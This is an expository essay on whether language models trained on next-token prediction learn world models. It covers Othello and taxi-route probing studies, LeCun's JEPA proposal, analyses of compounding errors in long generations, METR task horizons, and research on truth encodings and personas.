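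Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar structure in full-sized language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places and found that a linear probe could estimate each place's latitude and longitude. It could also estimate when historical figures had died. The location estimates were good across the world but much poorer within New York City.

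A linguist might reply that writers mention neighbouring cities together, so a map can come from counting which names occur near each other. This is probably part of the explanation, and it counts against LeCun's claim, because it means the corpus as a whole contains a map of the world even though no single sentence does. Researchers have used similar probes to look for truth encodings, which are patterns that separate true statements from false ones.

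A map of places is not a world model in LeCun's sense, because it includes no actions. The Othello network comes closer, because it keeps track of a state that changes with each move. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the transcript records everything that happens in the game, while a newspaper records very little of what happens in a city.

### Good predictions from a wrong map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether such internal structure is coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The trained models almost always gave legal routes from the start to the destination.

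Vafa and colleagues compared routes instead of using probes. If "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same junction, a model with a coherent map must allow exactly the same turns after both. If two routes lead to different junctions, the model must allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. Models that gave nearly perfect directions often failed these tests. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over the top of others.

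The errors mattered when the researchers closed 1% of the streets and the model had to find detours. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Models trained on random routes coped better than those trained on the shortest routes, presumably because random routes include turns that a driver taking the shortest route would never make. Li and colleagues had also obtained their best Othello network by training on random games. Real text is more like the shortest routes, because writers mostly describe what people do and seldom what would happen if people did something else.

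*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measures a network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in a certain way when it learns something new, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*. A network that has really learned how a simulated system works should use that knowledge when it adapts to another task about the same system. The networks did so in the simplest examples, but MIT reports that the ability "faded fast" as the examples became more complex.

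In one example, a transformer trained on simulated orbits accurately predicted the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This would have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but its answers implied a strange formula that differed from one set of solar systems to another.

Their Othello result helps to explain why. When networks adapted to new tasks, they tended to treat two boards as the same if the same next moves were legal on both, even if the discs lay differently. The next-token loss gives a reason for this. If two boards allow the same next moves, confusing them doesn't raise the loss on the next token, only on later tokens once the games diverge. Training therefore pushes the network strongly to learn what matters for the next move, and less strongly to represent the whole board separately.

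This is compatible with Li's experiments, because a probe can recover nearly the whole board from a network that still relies on a cruder grouping when it learns something new. Together, the studies are evidence against the view that next-token prediction yields only word patterns, and against the view that good predictions prove a correct model of the world. They don't establish how far the findings apply to the largest language models, which have been trained on far more varied data than small transformers trained on taxi rides.

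### Predicting representations instead of words

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), comes from his work on video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens of thousands. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a system may be able to predict that there will be a wall, but not the pattern of the carpet. LeCun says his group spent about ten years trying to predict video in full detail and failed.

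A JEPA is trained in these steps:

1. Take two related inputs, such as the beginning of a video clip and its continuation.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation.
3. A predictor takes the representation of the beginning and tries to predict that of the continuation. It can also receive an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm.
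4. The loss is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it. No part of the system has to reproduce the pixels.

The encoder can reach zero loss without learning anything if it turns every input into the same numbers, because the prediction is then always right. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, researchers add a rule that the representations must differ between inputs.

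Suppose each frame shows a ball at rest and a leaf that flickers at random between −1 and +1. A system that has to predict the whole next frame can do no better than guess 0 for the leaf, which gives an average squared error of 1. Now suppose an encoder keeps only one number per frame, which must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all clips. If it keeps the leaf, the numbers for two frames agree half the time and differ by 2 the other half, so the average squared difference is 2. If it keeps the ball's position, suitably scaled, the difference is 0. A constant would also give a difference of 0, but its variance would be 0 instead of the required 1. Training therefore favours an encoder that keeps the ball's position and ignores the leaf.

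LeCun compares this with science. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount, without using the positions of the molecules, which nobody could measure.

To plan, the system starts from its representation of the present and tries out a sequence of imagined actions. The predictor computes where each would lead, and an optimisation procedure changes the actions until the predicted result is as close as possible to the goal. The system carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that engineers have controlled rockets this way since the 1960s, but with models that people wrote by hand.

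Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then plan how an arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. The robot recordings were necessary because a system can't learn from video alone what its own actions will do. Video shares this weakness with text such as the doctors' notes on treatments X and Y, where the people who chose the actions knew something hidden. Letting the system act removes the problem.

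The results so far don't show that LeCun's approach works better than the alternatives. V-JEPA models make larger prediction errors when a video shows something physically impossible. But when Meta released a harder test, IntPhys 2, it reported that current video models did little better than chance. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates images of a virtual world in response to a user's actions, which is close to LeCun's definition of a world model, but it produces pixels, which he advises researchers not to predict.

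### Next-token prediction as a joint embedding

In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a result that makes the contrast between JEPAs and language models less sharp. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show that the next-token loss already has the form of a JEPA loss. A language model turns the context c into a list of numbers h(c), and has another list w for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, written h(c)·w. If y is the token that came next, the loss is

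−log P(y | c) = −h(c)·w_y + log Σᵥ exp(h(c)·wᵥ)

The sum runs over all tokens v. The first term measures the prediction, and it falls as the context's representation better fits the next token's. The second term prevents collapse because it rises when the context fits every token well. If all tokens had the same representation, the loss would be the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits for 50,000 tokens.

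So a language model does compare representations during training, but Balestriero and LeCun distinguish it by the pairs it learns from. They call two independent observations of the same scene "good views", such as two people's captions of one photograph of a dog on a beach. Both captions mention the dog and the beach but in different words, so an encoder that has to match them learns to ignore the wording. A language model learns from pairs made up of the beginning of a document and its next token. These share the writer's style and choice of words as well as the subject, and the model uses part of its representation for that style and word choice.

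To test this, Balestriero and LeCun trained the same network in several ways on the captions of 29,000 photographs, and compared each version with a separately trained image network. For every photograph and its caption, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Two unrelated networks would share 1%. The network trained on good views shared 6.2%, and the one trained to predict the next token shared 4.2%. Putting two captions of the same photograph into one document raised the next-token figure only to 4.3%. This suggests that the difference comes from the objective and not just from extra information about which captions belong together.

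At a larger scale, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters reached 18.4% agreement with image representations on another set of images. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times the size, reached 15.4%. On the same corpus, training with the good views took 42 times fewer samples, or 14 times fewer tokens, than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement. Balestriero and LeCun call next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to representations that match those of images.

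There are good reasons for caution. The researchers haven't proved that the formula implies worse agreement with images, and call this a prediction to test. Their theory also doesn't cover JEPAs with a learned predictor that takes actions as input, the kind LeCun wants to use for planning. Agreement between neighbours measures whether two networks find the same things similar, not whether either can predict what happens when someone pushes a table, and a text JEPA of this kind doesn't write answers. The large corpus consisted of the original descriptions of web images and captions written by an image-captioning program, so the text already contained some information about what the images show. Both researchers work for AMI Labs, which has a commercial interest in the outcome.

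Even so, the results are some evidence against LeCun's 2022 claim. Larger language models agree better with networks trained on images, which would not happen if text lacked the necessary information. Balestriero and LeCun also matched text networks to image networks from the pattern of similarities alone, without any image-caption pairs. A program then had to classify pictures into 100 categories. Its first five guesses included the right category 64% of the time with their text JEPA, compared with up to 56% in earlier work with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and 5% by chance. This suggests that Bender and Koller's octopus, given many photographs without captions, could begin to work out which ones show bears.

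## LeCun's claim that errors accumulate with every token

LeCun's other well-known argument concerns how language models generate text, and it would apply even if a model could learn everything about the world from text. An autoregressive model never deletes a token, so LeCun expects a long answer to go wrong somewhere and stay wrong. On a September 2025 seminar slide quoted by PPC Land, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

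### The formula and its assumptions

Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01, the probability that an answer is still correct is 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.00004 at 1,000. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the length at which half the answers are still correct as roughly ln 2 / e. That is about 70 tokens for e = 0.01 and 700 for e = 0.001. Better training can make e smaller, but halving e only doubles this length.

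Miranda accepts the algebra and questions the three assumptions behind it: a constant error rate, independent errors, and no way back after an error.

A constant error rate is unrealistic because most tokens carry little risk. In a sentence about Australia's capital, the model may get the city wrong but is very unlikely to miss the "of" after "capital". Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has only 20 places where the model could go wrong, each with a probability of 0.01. The answer then has about an 82% chance of being correct.

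Errors also cluster. Suppose a model never errs on half of the questions, and e is 0.02 on the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.01 per token, but half of its 1,000-token answers are correct. LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Fridman replied by asking whether a model's training might pull its text back towards the truth.

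The formula also applies to text that isn't produced autoregressively. Whether a text comes from a human author or from a system that produces the whole answer at once, the probability that it is fully correct is the product of (1 − eₜ) over all tokens, where eₜ is the chance that token t is wrong if everything before it was right. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on eₜ staying high throughout a long text, and whether it does is an empirical question.

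One candidate for a redesign is the energy-based model, which gives a whole answer a single score and so doesn't have to choose its first word before evaluating the rest. The drawback, according to *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), is that turning such scores into probabilities requires adding them up over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. An autoregressive model needs only a sum over the vocabulary at each token.

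### Adding a way back

Now suppose that a model can repair its mistakes. At each token, a correct text goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability r. Let c be the long-run share of time that the text spends in the correct state. Departures and returns must balance in the long run:

c × e = (1 − c) × r, so c = r / (e + r)

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, c is 0.91. A text that starts out correct settles near this value within a few dozen tokens and is still there at 1,000 tokens, where LeCun's formula gives 0.00004. If repairs are rare, with r = 0.001, c falls to 0.09.

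Whether repairs help depends on what counts as a correct answer. They don't change the chance that the text contains no mistake anywhere, which is still (1 − e)ⁿ. Someone who wants the result of a calculation doesn't mind a slip that the model corrects two lines later, but a repair comes too late if the model has already deleted a customer's files.

A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong post, thinks this settles the matter, because a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Miranda proposes plotting success against length to see whether LeCun's curve or the two-state model fits better. He expects the main difference to be between systems with and without a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a proof and lets the model try again.

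### Drift away from human text

A stronger version of the argument does not assume a fixed e. In pretraining, a model only continues human text, but in use it has to continue its own, which may differ slightly from anything in the corpus. Its predictions are less reliable on such text, so its next token may differ even more.

The LessWrong user Razied, whom *Contra LeCun* quotes, illustrates this with chess. ChatGPT would at some point write that a player had taken the queen when the queen was still on the board. Chess books don't make this mistake, so the model had few examples of how to continue after it. It treated the capture as a fact, and its moves soon made no sense. This failure requires an imperfect predictor, unlike that of the clinic model, which predicted the notes perfectly and still went wrong by picking a treatment without a test.

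Razied also offers a derivation. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. Compare how probable a typical text from the model is under p with how probable a typical human text of the same length is. The ratio changes with the number of steps n like 2^(−τn), where

τ = KL(q‖p) + entropy of q − entropy of p

τ can be negative, although Razied concludes that it is always positive and that the model's text therefore becomes exponentially less plausible as human writing. In the Australian example, people write Canberra 80% of the time. For a model that gives each city a probability of ½, τ is 0.60 bits per sentence. For the overconfident model, which gives Canberra a probability of 0.99, τ is −0.38 because the model's text consists almost entirely of the more likely answer.

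A positive τ doesn't show that the text is getting worse either. After 100 separate sentences from the ½ model, the ratio is 2⁻⁶⁰, yet the hundredth sentence is as good as the first. *Contra LeCun* similarly replies that readers care whether each step makes sense given the text so far, not whether the whole sequence is probable. Razied's chess example is the better argument, because there the mistakes do make later moves worse. When Razied repeated the test with GPT-4, the model played legally for about 25 moves before losing track of the board.

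### What the theory of imitation predicts

Researchers in imitation learning have long studied the same problem in self-driving cars. A car that has drifted to the edge of the road receives camera images that its careful human driver never recorded. Suppose the system errs with probability ε at each step, never recovers, and pays a cost of 1 for every step from the first error onwards. An error at step t of a drive with H steps then costs H − t + 1, so the expected cost is at most

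ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) ≈ εH²/2

With ε = 0.001, that comes to about 5 for 100 steps and 20 for 200, so doubling the length quadruples the total. For a system that recovered immediately, it would total only εH, or 0.1 for 100 steps. The quadratic bound comes from Ross and Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that a simple three-state problem can reach it.

Foster and colleagues found that this result depends partly on the loss. They proved that a system trained with the logarithmic loss falls short of a deterministic expert, one that always does the same thing in the same situation, by at most

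8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward for a whole sequence, N the number of policies the system could have learned, n the number of recordings, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. The sequence length H doesn't appear in the bound. With R = 1, a million possible policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether the sequence has 100 steps or 10,000.

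The length drops out because the logarithmic loss, added up over a recording, measures how well the system matches the whole sequence. The system and the expert also meet the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is in control.

This guarantee requires that the network can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step can earn a separate reward of up to 1, R equals H and the shortfall can grow in proportion to length. The guarantee also improves more slowly as recordings are added if the expert may choose differently in the same situation, as human writers do.

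In their experiments, Foster and colleagues saw no significant growth in error with length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. But a transformer that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences.

No network represents all the writers on the internet exactly, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token prediction can then miss the best available model. If the squared distance between that model's texts and the writers' is 0.0001, training may instead select a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to length, reaching roughly 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens. They also prove that no loss that adds up errors token by token can avoid this growth in general. A different estimator could avoid it, but nobody can compute that estimator for realistic problems.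 This gives LeCun some support, though a worst case that grows in proportion to length is much weaker than his claim.

Cao and Vempala's theorem about indistinguishable text limits how far a model drifts within k tokens of human text, however long the document is. The test compares the next k tokens of a real document with k tokens the model writes after the same beginning. Because that beginning always comes from the real document, the theorem doesn't cover what the model writes after thousands of its own tokens. A larger k would cover longer passages, but the required network grows roughly with the cube of k, and the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially.

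### Measured drift in base models

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* compared the entropy of a model's own text with its loss on human text. The entropy of each new word rose as an older recurrent network and GPT-2 kept writing. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with base models of up to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a program and let them continue. The entropy kept rising in the models' continuations, while the loss per token on the human originals stayed flat or fell slightly towards the end.

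Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. Even for the newer models, the fitted trend implies that reducing the gap to a tenth of its size would take a model around 50 million times as large. On computer programs, the gap shrank noticeably faster as models grew.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare tokens. A model has to give some probability to each of many words that appeared only once in its training data, and when it writes one, it has too little data to predict what should follow. If the frequency of the word with rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of writing such a word scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training examples. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so more data barely reduces the chance. For the programs, α was about 1.5, so eight times as much data halves it.

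These results support the drift argument for base models that sample from their full probabilities. Rising entropy goes with incoherent text, but it doesn't measure how many statements are false. Developers can also reduce entropy by making the program avoid improbable tokens, which makes the text less varied. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of requests and good answers, lowered entropy too, and lowered it too far in the largest models. An older study, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), found that models could recover from a distorted beginning, and that the loss of quality was small and didn't grow with the beginning's length. It used other measures and much weaker models, so it doesn't refute the newer result.

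### Models that continue their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on long tasks in which every step is easy. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or general knowledge.

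Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of those that answered without written reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, this would have taken about 69 turns. The models became less accurate on individual steps as the task went on, so they did worse than LeCun's formula would predict from their first steps.

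To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When all of those answers were correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more false answers the conversation contained, the more errors the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce plausible continuations will follow a record full of errors with another error. This is close to Razied's account of the chess games, although a conversation full of wrong sums may resemble human text.

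Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training with rewards may have taught them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The explanation could also be simpler, since the program removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation and they worked out each new turn without referring to it. Removing old turns helped the other models too, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

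In a further test, the models received many words at once and had to give the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with success in at least 80% of trials, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed at more than six steps. GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.0001 per step. With an e of 0.01, it would have succeeded in about three of every ten billion trials, even if each step took only one token.

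So autoregressive writing does not make early collapse inevitable, since GPT-5 still produces its reasoning one token at a time. But GPT-5 has had extensive post-training, so this result is weak evidence of what its base model could do. The task is also artificial, and it is easier than work in which each step depends on the last, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured repair directly in a small Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning. The model kept a numbered ledger and never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of its numbers by 10, and the model kept counting from the false number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct number, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually after one step. In the two-state model, r was close to 0 without outside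 information and close to 1 with it. One small model on one task can't establish typical values of r, but the difference suggests why checks and tool outputs help so much.

Voting can keep errors out of the record. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied it to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system asked language models repeatedly until one answer had a clear lead, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

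A calculation shows why this works. Suppose a single answer is wrong with probability 0.001, all wrong answers agree, and an answer needs a lead of three votes. The wrong answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + 999³) ≈ 10⁻⁹

This gives a 99.9% chance of getting through all the moves, while a system with one vote per move would have almost no chance. But the errors in the votes have to be independent, and the puzzle has a known method and short, separate steps. Sinha and colleagues gained only a little from majority voting on their sums.

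### Task horizons

The organisation METR tests AI systems on longer and more realistic work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length.

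OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and frontier horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, whereas LeCun's formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake.

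A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 16 hours or will finish a given 16-hour task. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all came from software and research, and agents do worse in messier settings. The recent agents have also been post-trained and can use tools, so their horizons don't measure next-token prediction alone.

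Reliability still falls with task length. METR found that the horizon for 80% success was between a sixth and a quarter of the horizon for 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared such results with a model in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. This model is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it fitted METR's data well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), which is somewhat longer than METR measured.

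Ord has since changed his mind. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports, he now thinks that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on. Later analyses use the curve

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where S is the probability of success on a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and κ = 1 means a constant risk. A κ below 1 means that the risk falls. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With κ = 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with METR's finding.

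*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that the same curve appears if tasks simply differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per minute on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, and neither risk changes. The average risk at the start is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and the average risk across all the tasks still running is about 1.5%. Horizon curves therefore can't show whether agents become more reliable as they work or whether some tasks are easier for them. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to run the same agent on the same task many times and record when it fails.

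## When a lower loss rewards tracking the truth, and when it does not

Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after a conversation full of wrong answers. Pretraining rewards this behaviour if false statements tend to appear near other false statements, because a model that recognises one can better predict what follows. Training can therefore reward a model for detecting truth even though the loss does not measure it. But the model lowers its loss by telling different kinds of text apart, and the distinction between true and false may not be the most useful one for prediction.

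### Why one false statement predicts another

Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than other writers to add that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) generalize this as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, under which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with false ones.

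They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had given each mention of an event a factuality code. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite code, 2.09% were "certain-false". If the codes were independent, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. So if one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

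This is weaker support than it sounds, because these codes record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether its claims are true. In "The bridge did not collapse", the collapse counts as certainly false, although the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show clustering of denied events rather than false claims. The effect is also small, since knowing the code of one mention reduces the uncertainty about another by only about 0.0003 bits. Conspiracy forums would presumably show much stronger clustering than news articles, but the study has no figures for them.

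### The gain from knowing whether a passage is true

Ravfogel and colleagues designed an artificial corpus to calculate what a model could gain. Each text names a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute out of N possible ones. In a share ρ of the texts, both attributes are correct. In the rest, a program picks both at random.

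Consider the loss on the last word. Suppose a model knows every correct attribute but ignores whether the first half of the text was true. Its best probability for the correct attribute is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, and for each other attribute it is (1 − ρ)/N. When N is large, the small extra term on the correct attribute hardly matters, and the average loss is close to

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ [(1 − ρ)/N] = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ N

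Now suppose the model also knows whether the text is true. In a true text, it predicts the last word with certainty and loses nothing. In a false text, it can only spread its probability evenly and loses log₂ N bits. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ N, so the knowledge saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ and measures the uncertainty about whether a text is true. It is 1 bit when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all are.

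When there are many attributes, a random one is rarely correct, so the model can infer with near certainty from the first half of a text whether the text is true. With 512 attributes and ρ = ½, a text that starts with a correct pair is true with probability 512/513. With only two attributes, a random one is correct half the time, and even perfect information about which texts were true would lower the loss by only 0.31 bits.

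When the corpus is mostly true, most of the reduction in loss from knowing whether a text is true comes from the false texts. At ρ = 0.99, knowing that a text is true lowers the loss on its last word by 0.014 bits, while knowing that it is false lowers it by 6.6 bits. The model achieves the larger reduction by lowering the probability of the correct attribute from 0.99 to 1/N. A model trained this way learns to detect when a text is false and uses this to continue the text with more false statements.

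### How a one-layer network detects a mismatch

A transformer needs only one layer to learn this. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a version small enough to read directly. When it receives "France", the network adds a component for the attribute it has memorised, Paris, and subtracts one for France. When it receives "Paris", it adds a component for its subject, France, and subtracts one for Paris. In a true text such as "France Paris", the four components cancel. After "France Rome", the sum is Paris minus France plus Italy minus Rome. If each component has a length of 1 and they are at right angles, the squared length of this sum is 4 instead of 0.

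The network then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales its internal numbers to a fixed overall length. After a mismatch, the leftover components take up part of that length, so less remains for the evidence about the second subject, and the prediction becomes less certain. After a match, the evidence keeps its strength and the network confidently predicts the correct attribute. The same step creates a truth encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the position of the first attribute, a flat boundary can separate true from false texts only after normalisation.

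In a fuller version with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, the network learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and then gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even in false texts. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a linear probe suddenly began to distinguish true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the network stopped giving correct attributes a high probability in false texts. This order makes sense, since a network can't detect that a statement contradicts a fact it hasn't learned. The second phase came later when ρ was higher. It still occurred at ρ = 0.999, but not when every text was true.

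Ravfogel and colleagues say that "truth" in their work means only the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If most writers in a corpus gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would treat Canberra as the mismatch.

### Signs of the same process in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues then moved to English sentences about facts such as where people were born or what languages they speak. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, and trained transformers of up to nine layers on the pairs. The models again memorised facts first and developed the truth encoding later. This shows that ordinary transformers learn the pattern when it is in the data, but the researchers had built it into this data themselves.

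A better test used Meta's Llama 3 8B, which learned from ordinary text. The model had to complete a true sentence about which language someone speaks. The correct word was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe of the middle and later layers separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activity in one layer from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones, the correct word tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The model's predictions therefore depend on something along the direction the probe found. The lower probability after false sentences would be weaker evidence on its own, because a model might copy a pattern of mismatched names.

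The researchers could follow both abilities through the training of Pythia-6.9B because its developers published copies of the model from many stages. The last column gives the chance that the probe scores a true context above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score for true against false context |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
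| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. The effect of a false context on the model's uncertainty kept growing after memorisation slowed, which fits the theory. But the truth encoding formed gradually across many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that layer normalisation produced it. Their small network shows one way a truth encoding can arise, but how large models compute theirs is still unknown.

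### Personas: writers who are reliable across subjects

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an older explanation, based on who wrote the text. Public health agencies and encyclopedias are usually right about many subjects and write in a similar style. The paper calls such a cluster of truthful writers a persona. It hypothesizes that a model infers from the text so far which persona is writing, then continues as that persona would. If so, the model can apply what it has learned about reliable writers to a subject on which it has seen few of them.

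In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the original results, larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they had become better at reproducing popular errors. A 2022 study found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. Both results are poor evidence about the models of 2026, but they showed early on that a better predictor of text need not give truer answers.

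Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, a model that had already been instruction-tuned. A probe given only the model's activity as it processed the question could predict better than chance whether the coming answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. Since the model hadn't written the answer yet, the probe must have picked up something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption.

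They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful before this training and 74% after. By human ratings, the share rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers instead lowered the automated judge's figure to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement. A fifth of the questions was enough for the full effect. This suggests Alpaca had already learned to distinguish reliable from unreliable answers, and the extra training changed which kind it gave.

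Part of the gain may come from the benchmark itself, because "no" is often the right answer to its questions. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering the share to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the pretraining data causes this by building corpora of arithmetic written by invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator between 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one corpus, some agents used each operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no group of agents was reliable overall.

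A small transformer trained on the first corpus could extend an agent's honesty to an operator that the agent had never used in the training data. A transformer trained on the second corpus had no stable pattern to extend, and it predicted false answers even for the most truthful agent. Probes on the first model could recover both the true and the false answer before it wrote either, whichever agent was writing. The network seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the agent.

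The persona account only works if truthful writers share some visible sign, such as formal prose. That sign is easy to find in the arithmetic corpus, where every line starts with the agent's name. Ravfogel and colleagues' network has no such sign and instead compares each statement with what it has memorised. Real models may do both. Joshi and colleagues warn that they don't know which features make up the persona, or whether those features have any real connection to truth. For example, a model that relies on formal prose would treat a well-written conspiracy theory as true.

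### What truth probes detect

Researchers usually train a truth probe on a network's activity as it reads statements they have already labelled true or false. The probe can succeed by using any difference between the two sets. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early probes of this kind in 2023. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found a year later that these probes failed on negated versions of the same statements. A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true may be reacting to the familiar pair of names.

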